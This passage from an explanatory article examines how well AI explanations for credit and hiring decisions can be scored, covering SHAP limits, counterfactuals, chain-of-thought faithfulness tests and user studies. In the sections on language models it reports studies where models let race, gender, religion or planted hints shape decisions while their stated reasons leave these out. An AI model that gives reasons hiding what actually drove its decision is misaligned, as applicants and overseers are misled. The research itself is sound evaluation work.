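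Now suppose someone sees the SHAP value and has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "a larger balance raises the score" and "a larger balance lowers it". For any rule they use:

lowest success rate when the first is true + lowest success rate when the second is true ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on SHAP values can guarantee better results than guessing.

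The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't imply that SHAP values mislead people half the time in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-feature models, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the model's local direction in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested whether attributions could show if increasing a feature would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

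The theorem also does not invalidate SHAP's own definition. A value of 0.20 can be an exact share of the difference from the average, even if it is useless for predicting what more savings would do. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, since SHAP satisfies both requirements in the theorem. Its difficulties arise partly because it satisfies them, as attributions that have to add up to a difference from the average depend on people very unlike the applicant.

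For a smooth model, the gradient correctly shows how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. For larger changes, the surest method is to change the input and run the model again. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. But a bank that wants to know how a $10,000 increase in one applicant's balance would change the output may need only one run, so it has little reason to rely on a SHAP value instead.

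### When does an explanation narrow down the model?

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution answers a particular question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's behaviour that the output alone didn't. Their definition involves three sets of models:

1. All the models that the recipient considers possible, for example all decision trees.
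2. Those that would give the applicant the score she received.
3. Those that would also make her explanation correct.

Imagine a random sample of other applicants. The models in the second set can produce various patterns of scores for these people. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, the models in the third set can no longer produce all of those patterns. In symbols, with S for the sample:

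Pr(patterns on S after the explanation ⊊ patterns on S before it) > 0

This standard is easy to meet, since an explanation only has to rule out one pattern. Yet a perfectly faithful explanation can still fail to meet it. If the letter only repeats the applicant's refusal score of 0.95, it is accurate but adds no new information.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
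|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The depth of the tree has a known limit |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The depth of the tree has a known limit |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | The model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

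The nearest counterfactual is more informative because it shows the model's decision for a whole region of profiles. If the closest approved profile is a certain distance from the applicant's, the model must refuse every profile closer than that. But most software does not guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the nearest. Without that guarantee, the applicant learns the decision for only one additional profile, which may reveal nothing about the others if the model is sufficiently irregular.

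The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP values depend on the model's behaviour over a much wider area. On continuous data, however, they depend only on the average output and on people who share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as a balance of $4,000.00. Almost nobody in a random sample does. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore assign any scores to the people in the sample and use tiny branches elsewhere to produce the required SHAP values. The same is true for any finite number of explanations, so collecting a thousand of them doesn't help.

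This argument fits some credit data badly. Thousands of applicants have the same value for "missed payment", and many other fields have only a few options. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are informative for models that are constant within the cells of a fixed grid, a setting closer to such data. Their exception is a model with two features that always take the same value. SHAP then also depends on combinations that never occur, and a model could change its behaviour on those combinations without anyone noticing.

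The definition also counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. A bizarre model that no bank would train stays in the set if it is compatible with the explanation. Someone who considers that model extremely unlikely may still reasonably learn something from the explanation, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning for future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can help people find errors in code or explore data, but they object to relying on them in high-risk decisions, where people expect the conclusions they draw to hold.

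The positive results need just as much caution. Limiting a tree's depth makes SHAP values informative, but the proof relies on covering all the tree's branches. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million end points, so the proof needs a sample at least about that large. "Informative" here doesn't mean that a loan applicant would learn anything useful. The paper's earlier title, *Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions*, overstates the current theorems, given the result for nearest counterfactuals.

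### Credit for irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, two of the SHAP critics whom Günther and colleagues cite, object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. They found classifiers for which exact SHAP values give irrelevant features more importance than relevant ones.

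A simpler lender, which refuses anyone with high debt or a short account history, shows part of the problem. Half of all applicants have high debt and, independently, half have a short history. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the average output is 0.75. One applicant has high debt and a long history. Her debt alone guarantees the refusal, and her long history belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees it. SHAP gives her debt 0.375 and her long history −0.125, as though the history had counted in her favour, but it made no difference because the lender refuses everyone with high debt.

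One reply is that −0.125 is the correct answer to a different question. For someone who doesn't yet know about her debt, the long history lowers the chance of refusal from 75% to 50%. Once the debt is known, the history has no effect, and SHAP averages these two effects. Huang and Marques-Silva give another reply in later work with Olivier Letoffe. They trace the failures to the value function, the rule that defines the model's output when only some features are known, and propose other value functions that avoid these failures. On this view, the fault lies in how people usually compute SHAP rather than in Shapley's formula.

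Neither reply helps an applicant who receives the usual SHAP values as the reasons for her refusal. She would be wrong to think that her long history had improved her chances in this decision. The logical definition is closer to what she is asking, but it considers every possible combination of features, including unrealistic ones. Finding the minimal sets can also take far too long for a large model.

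### Regions in which an explanation holds

The provider can check whether the model behaves differently just beyond the explained case. In their 2026 paper on explanation cards (documents that accompany explanations), Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals and SHAP values become informative when they are reported with a region in which they are stable.

For a counterfactual, this region is a range for each feature within which the model would still approve the applicant. In one of their examples, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, a refused applicant would be approved if she opened a savings account and saved 100 Deutschmarks. She would still be approved if she saved more or her housing changed, as long as she didn't open a checking account. A new job or another dependant could change the result. The ranges show her which changes are safe, which she couldn't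 have learned from the figure of 100 marks alone.

Even a tiny region makes a counterfactual informative in the mathematical sense, so the provider has to report the region's size. A region that covers balances from $13,990 to $14,010 would be of little use to someone saving for two years. The provider also needs a sound way to establish the region. In a small decision tree, the provider can read it off the branches, but for a large neural network, testing some random points inside the region would not guarantee the result for the others.

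SHAP values are stable if they change by no more than a stated amount for everyone in a region around the person whose prediction is being explained. The explanation is informative if the region contains a positive share of the population and the permitted changes are small enough. But stable SHAP values can still mislead about whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the prediction. In one example from the heart disease model, the SHAP values for age rose with age among patients similar to one woman, but her predicted risk fell when only her age increased.

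This problem disappears if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate functions of single features. The SHAP value of age then depends only on age. Günther and colleagues measure how close a model comes to this within a region. They take all the people with the same value of a feature, compute how much that feature's SHAP value varies among them, and average this variance over the region. If this unexplained variance is at most ε for each of d features, an additive model g fits the original model f with

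mean squared error ≤ d²ε

The additive model replaces each SHAP value with its average among people who share that feature value. Its error for one person is therefore the sum of d deviations, each with a mean square of at most ε. The square of a sum of d numbers is at most d times the sum of their squares, so the model's mean squared error is at most d × dε, or d²ε.

With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the mean squared error is at most 0.01. This allows a typical error of 0.1, which could easily change a loan decision if the refusal score runs from 0 to 1. Each SHAP value typically deviates by only 0.01, but the bound covers the case where all ten deviations point the same way. If the deviations were uncorrelated, the typical error would be about 0.03.

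The three-feature loan model fails this check. Suppose again that 30% of applicants have high debt and, independently, 30% have missed a payment. With zero as the reference value, the SHAP value of high debt is 0.80 for people who have paid on time and 0.40 for those who haven't, which averages 0.68 among people with high debt. The same goes for missed payments. An additive reading would therefore give the applicant with all three problems a refusal score of 0.10 + 0.68 + 0.68 + 0.05 = 1.51, but her actual score is 0.95. The largest unexplained variance is about 0.010, so the theorem's upper bound on the mean squared error is 0.09, and the actual error is 0.034. The SHAP values are exact for each applicant, but adding up their averages is not a reliable way to predict the model's output.

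### Should the provider use a readable model instead?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. Günther and colleagues quote her warning that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Her central argument is that an explanation matching the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputed the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

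The first argument proves less than it seems to, because an explanation of one refusal doesn't have to match the model everywhere, and a counterfactual with a verified region can be entirely correct within that region. The informativeness results strengthen Rudin's case by showing that the recipient usually can't tell from the explanation itself where its limits are. If the model is readable, she or someone acting for her can look them up.

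The additivity result strengthens the case. If a credit model's SHAP values leave almost no variance unexplained across all applicants, an additive model can closely reproduce its outputs, and the provider could use that model instead. If the unexplained variance is large, people can't safely read the SHAP values as separate effects. The justification for a complex model with useful SHAP explanations is strongest between these extremes, when the model is roughly additive within each small group of applicants but differs between groups.

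An interpretable model helps only if people can understand it. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP values can be uninformative even for additive models when each feature's function can be a tree of any depth. The applicant learns only the function's value at her own balance. The provider has to show her the whole curve, or at least the part covering balances she might reach, and the curve has to be simple enough to follow.

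Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability. This weakens Schnurr's assumption that readable models are usually less accurate, at least for data like a lender's. A readable model could still be less accurate for a particular bank, and even a small loss of accuracy could be expensive over millions of loans. The comparison also didn't cover medical images, whose individual pixels have no meaning that a readable model could use.

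A readable model can sometimes make the same decisions as the original without reproducing its scores. The three-feature loan model isn't additive, but a scorecard that gives one point for high debt and one for a missed payment, and refuses anyone with at least one point, makes the same decision for every possible applicant. It loses only the finer differences between scores, such as that between 0.90 and 0.95, which the lender may need to set interest rates.

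A provider can find out how much accuracy a readable model would lose by training an additive model or a short scorecard on the same data and comparing its errors with those of the black box on new applicants. If the difference is negligible, the bank seems to have little reason to accept post-hoc explanations and the uncertainty about how far they hold. If the complex model is clearly better, the provider has a reason to keep it, but the bank still can't tell from a high faithfulness score where the explanations stop being true.

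## Can the written reasons of a language model be scored?

An employer can give a language model a job description and a résumé, ask whether to interview the candidate, and receive a decision with a paragraph of reasons. Such a tool would be high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications. The reasons are easier to read than a list of SHAP values, but no formula ties them to the decision. The model writes them as it writes any other text, and they can be fluent and plausible without being the grounds for the decision.

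Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told several models not to discriminate and gave them résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. When they added realistic details, such as a company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. They examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

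The gender gap varied across the thirteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), from 1.9 points in favour of men to 5.8 points in favour of women, and two models had almost none. A near-zero gap is weak evidence that a model is fair, though, since Karvonen and Marks saw gaps appear in previously unbiased models when they added the company details.

### Changing one fact about an applicant

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turned this comparison into a general test. They applied it to seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions:

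1. A language model reads a small sample of applications and suggests facts that could affect the decision.
2. For each fact, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one that promotes the fact and one that removes or weakens it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The researchers check whether the decision flips significantly more often in one direction than in the other.
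5. Another language model, acting as judge, counts how often the reasons cite the fact when the decision flips.

If a fact has a significant effect and the reasons cite it in at most 30% of the flips, the researchers call it an "unverbalized bias", whether or not its influence is unfair. The effects they found ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the application included a sentence identifying the applicant with a minority religion, but its reasons cited religion in only 12.4% of the flips. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasons described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A loan officer who saw only one version would have had no cause for suspicion.

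The test has some weaknesses. A rewritten application may differ in more than the intended fact, and a quality check removed 42% of the candidate facts for reasons like this. Reasons that dismiss a fact as irrelevant also count as citing it, so a model could pass by denying that a fact matters even when it affects the model's answers. The researchers collected only one response per version, so a single flip may be due to chance if the model's answers vary between runs, although a significant effect over thousands of applications is not.

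Swapping a name also tests only the name's direct influence. In the artificial CVs of *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark with a known causal structure, gender affects the hiring label only through factors such as education and work experience. Changing only the name would miss gender's influence.

A score that looks only at flips has another problem, because reasons that mention everything in the application would get full marks. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) introduced a test that also counts needless mentions, and *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) simplified it. The evaluator inserts a word into each input and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. The score is the correlation between these two yes/no results:

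φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose an evaluator inserts a word into each of 100 résumés and 20 decisions change. The explanations mention the word in 15 of those 20 cases, and in 20 of the 80 cases where the decision stays the same. The mention rate among changed decisions is 75%, but φ, the correlation between mentioning the word and a changed decision, is only 0.42. The test doesn't measure whether an explanation uses the word sensibly, and it doesn't count synonyms as mentions.

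### Planting a hint

Most research on stated reasons uses multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, an approach Turpin et al. introduced in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin et al. added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. Models followed these cues without mentioning them in their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.

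Young also describes *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard knowledge tests. When a hint had influenced the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the answer switched to the hinted one, Young counted it as influenced and checked the reasoning:

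faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests that the difference is due to more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A provider that reports such a rate would therefore have to include the wording of its hints.

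The rates also depend on who judges the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a keyword search, backed by three other language models for unclear cases:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
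| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any matching reference to the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Most of the 43-point difference probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as independently derived.

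Which text the evaluator checks matters even more for someone affected by a decision. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If an employer sends candidates only the final answer, a good score for the reasoning text is weak evidence about the text they receive.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The planted hints were a person's political or ethical preferences instead of answers to quiz questions, and the reasoning counted as faithful only if it stated a decision to follow the preference. All 15 models stated this less often when the preference came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The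 difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The rate also fell for every model when it had to infer the preference from raw material. A hiring tool that retrieves résumés and emails works under these conditions, so a test that puts hints in the user's message could overstate how faithful the tool's reasons are.

Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a preference affects the answer without appearing as a reason:

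unverbalized adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If a model follows the preference in 60% of cases and its stated reasons disclose this in 80% of those, 12% of its answers have an undisclosed influence. For a second model that follows the preference in only 10% of cases and never discloses it, the rate is 10%. The second model's stated reasons are far less faithful, yet it produces slightly fewer such answers. A provider should report both how often a model follows the preference and how often its stated reasons disclose this when it does.

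### Cutting or editing the reasoning

Evaluators can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. According to Young, Lanham et al. (2023) tested Claude models this way by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. The effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps without editing the text. They stopped the reasoning before and after a step, let the model finish 50 times from each point, and compared the results:

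importance = P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing before it)

In one geometry problem, a general remark about checking the set-up had no effect, but a similar remark about the coordinates of one point uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable result, so reading the reasoning does not reliably show which parts mattered.

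Written reasoning often changes little because the model is already likely to reach the right answer. A small Qwen3 model in thinking mode was likely to do so from the first step in 61% of responses. Removing the later steps would rarely change such an answer, even if every step were correct and relevant. If a model gives the same answer without its written reasoning, the question may have been easy for it.

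A change in the answer doesn't prove that the written reasons are faithful either, because reasons that affect the decision may still leave out another influence on it, such as the applicant's religion. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) describes such tests as necessary but not sufficient. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a stronger criticism by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that existing tests can be seen as measuring the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its internal workings.

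The choice of cases can also raise the score. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, edited steps in arithmetic problems and checked whether the answer changed as it should. Some evaluators count only problems that the model originally solved, which raised the rate for GLM-5.3 by 7.4 percentage points. In general:

increase = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

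Here, A is 1 if the answer responds correctly to the edit, and C is 1 if the original answer was correct. If a model solves 80% of problems and responds correctly to edits in 70% of those but only 40% of the rest, its rate of correct responses is 64% over all problems and 70% over the solved ones alone. Many hiring decisions have no agreed correct answer, so filtering by correctness makes even less sense for them.

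### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network, and omitting the hint doesn't make the rest false. In their main experiments with three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the influenced cases as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same cases, including one that replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, and where the answer changed, the reasoning was faithful by that test's standard.

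They also measured whether a hint can influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. They took the reasoning a model had written with the hint, attached it to the question without the hint, and measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, with reasoning from the hinted run) − P(hinted answer, with reasoning from the plain run)

With the professor hint, the effect differed significantly from zero for all three models on every dataset. The written reasoning was therefore not merely a justification added after the model had produced its answer.

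This is a good argument against treating every omission as proof that the reasoning is fake, but it would not reassure a rejected candidate. If her gender changed how the model weighed her experience, the reasoning may have contributed to the rejection and still left out what she most needed to know. As with the feature attribution metrics, the disagreement is partly about how to interpret the text, since the considerations it lists can have affected the decision without being the main ones.

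Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is weaker. If incompleteness is the cause, they reason, further attempts should produce a text that mentions the hint. Their score, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts does so. If n sampled answers follow the hint and c of them mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 for k = 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and more attempts hardly raised the score for hints in metadata or visual markers. A high score can also occur when most explanations omit the hint. If only 10 of 100 answers influenced by the hint mention it, faithful@16 is already 0.84, but the candidate receives only one explanation. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the score alone can't separate incomplete reasoning from occasional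 faithfulness.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that some models gave the same answer to logically opposed questions and supported it with different arguments. An employer could run a similar check by asking a model whether candidate A is better qualified than B, and then whether B is better qualified than A.

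### Asking the model what would change its decision

A language model can also write its own counterfactual explanation for a rejected candidate, and the evaluator can check it by running the model on the changed input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the faithfulness of such explanations rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Young found no strong link between model size and whether models acknowledged hints, so improvement on one test may not carry over to another.

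In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by whether they help predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed two parameters originally named "max" and "min", it did so in only 1 of 30. An explanation that attributes the errors to the misleading names predicts this drop, so anyone with access to the model can test that explanation by changing the names.

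The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models became much better at it, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well. This result doesn't support the idea that a model has special access to its own reasons. A bank or employer should treat a model's statement about what would change its decision as a prediction, and test it by running the changed application through the model, preferably several times.

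### Scoring descriptions of internal components

Some researchers study the model's internal activity instead of its written reasons. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at a time. These components are called features, but they are different from input features like income or age. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model writes a description of each feature, such as "mentions of universities", and evaluators test how well the descriptions predict when the features are active.

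There are three common prediction tests:

- In simulation, a language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activity on every word or word fragment. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.
- In detection, a judge decides which passages activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a version with 14 passages, 10 of them random. A judge who always answered "none" could be right about 10 of the 14.
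- In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and a judge decides whether they fit the description.

Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a serious flaw in a public collection of fuzzing results. Passages that did not activate the feature averaged 3.6 marked words, while those that did averaged 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, given the number in inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on active and inactive passages) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Guessing gives 0.5.

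This does not show that the judges exploited the marks or that published rankings are wrong. In a simulation test without such clues, the average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions contained some information. But a high fuzzing score means little unless the evaluator also reports the score of a rule that ignores the description.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) adds an intervention test, because predicting when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does. The test strengthens the feature while the model writes, then compares the resulting text with text produced by strengthening random features. If the feature's description is "mentions of universities", the text produced by strengthening that feature should fit the description better than the other texts do.

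Interventions can also show that an internal representation affects decisions. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns of activity associated with race and gender and shifted them to a neutral midpoint. This reduced differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting they tested, and usually below 1. The reduction is good evidence that these representations contributed to the gaps, but it concerns averages over many résumés.

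Individual decisions are harder to explain. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave a language model three tools for reading another model's internal activity and asked it to predict the effects of prompt edits. None of the tools improved on predictions from the conversation alone. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Better methods may do more, since the same kinds of tools have helped to uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, and the experiment excluded tools that intervene on the internal activity. With current methods, a rejected candidate might learn that a feature for universities was active while the model read her résumé, which is unsurprising if the résumé names one, but she would not learn whether her university counted against her.

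## Do people use a system better when its explanations score well?

A provider that offers explainability scores as evidence of transparency assumes that higher-scoring explanations help loan officers and applicants more. The few studies that have tested this assumption found only a weak relationship between an explanation's score and how much it helps people. Very inaccurate explanations harm people's understanding, but small differences in scores have not reliably mattered, and even accurate explanations often don't improve people's decisions.

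### Levels of evaluation and human measures

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation, which Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, summarise:

- Functionally grounded evaluation uses computed metrics and involves no people.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as guessing what a model will decide.
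- Application-grounded evaluation observes experts at their real work, such as loan officers handling real applications.

A faithfulness score of 0.9 is a functionally grounded result, meaning it was measured without users. Most machine learning research evaluates explanations only at this level, partly because user studies are slow and expensive. Most of the evidence from studies with people comes from simplified tasks, often with participants recruited online, so it may not apply to a loan officer with years of experience.

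Researchers use several measures of how an explanation affects people:

| Measure | What the person does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output from the explanation | She may predict a refusal without noticing that it is a mistake |
| Error detection | Notices when the model is wrong | She may have noticed without the explanation |
| Appropriate reliance | Follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong | She may have reached the same decision alone |
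| Decision accuracy | Makes the final decision | Better and worse reliance can cancel out |
| Satisfaction | Rates the explanation | She may like an explanation that is false or empty |

### Counting right and wrong reliance

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 old applications whose correct outcomes the bank knows. The model's recommendation is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. She reviews comparable sets with the recommendation alone, with a persuasive explanation tool, and with a useful one.

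| | Recommendation only | Persuasive tool | Useful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly follows the model | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrongly overrides it | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrongly follows it | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Rightly overrides it | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| **Correct decisions** | **76** | **76** | **84** |

The persuasive tool doesn't change her accuracy, but it raises the number of wrong recommendations she accepts from 8 to 16. This is over-reliance, the risk behind Article 14's wording on automation bias and the draft standard's clause on testing for it. With the useful tool, she accepts more good recommendations but no more bad ones, and she is more accurate than the model alone. Both tools would get the same faithfulness score if they described the model equally well.

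This count is difficult to make with real credit data because a bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank also has to distinguish cases where the officer relied on the model from cases where she would have made the same decision anyway, for example by asking for her decision before she sees the model's.

### Does a more faithful explanation improve understanding?

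Baer and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 200 online participants. Each participant saw a series of curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each curve in class A or class B. The class depended on a short peak or valley hidden among similar ones, and a heatmap was meant to mark that part of the curve. The researchers shifted the heatmap so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the correct part, and tested each level on a separate group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right.

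| Heatmap overlap | Correct predictions | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Compared with the fully correct heatmap, performance dropped substantially at 70% and 55%, by about 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with both a loss of almost 15 percentage points and no loss. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because most participants were already close to guessing.

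Participants differed in ways the averages don't show. With a fully correct heatmap, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance. When the heatmap was only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% of their predictions right. In this task, people needed a fairly accurate explanation to do well, but some did poorly even with one.

A provider that raises its score from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore has little basis for claiming that people will understand its system better. But the percentages in this experiment measure overlap with a known answer, so an overlap of 85% is not the same as a faithfulness correlation of 0.85. Participants also took a median of only 12 minutes, and someone who uses a tool every day may learn more from it.

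Other researchers have compared the scores of real explanation methods with human results. Baer and colleagues review three such studies, all on images. Colin et al. found no clear link between faithfulness metrics and how well people predicted a model's output, and on some datasets people predicted worse with the more faithful explanations. Nguyen et al. found no relationship between the metrics and how well people and AI performed together. Kares et al. compared three methods and found that the best one differed depending on whether they used computed metrics, objective tasks or people's own ratings. These studies are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, and people can often recognise what is in a picture without any explanation.

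*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics with the ratings of 167 people. The 85 explanations were about poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and each received about 24 sets of ratings for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Across all the explanations, only the "trust score" correlated significantly with the combined rating. It measures how much closer the suggested profile is to real cases of its predicted class than to those of other classes. Its correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1.

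The correlations between metrics and ratings also varied by topic. The diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity levels, while no metric correlated significantly with the ratings for heart disease. Most of the statistical models that combined metrics predicted the ratings less accurately than the average rating did.

With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects. Every counterfactual was valid, meaning it did change the model's output, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a false one. The study also measured people's opinions, which may differ from what they can do with an explanation.

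### Do explanations improve decisions?

An influential 2021 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that making a model readable can help people understand it without helping them use it better. In the experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who saw the inner workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. Participants who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

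Gagan Bansal and colleagues, also in 2021, tested explanations with people judging whether product reviews were positive or negative. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Explanations written by experts made no difference on average. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of them with explanations, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

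More recent experiments fit this pattern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by always following it. People can therefore use a system badly by relying on it too little as well as too much, and explanations didn't correct the under-reliance here.

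*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with explanations written by a language model. People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The effect on reliance was small, and explanation type accounted for about 3% of the variation. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.

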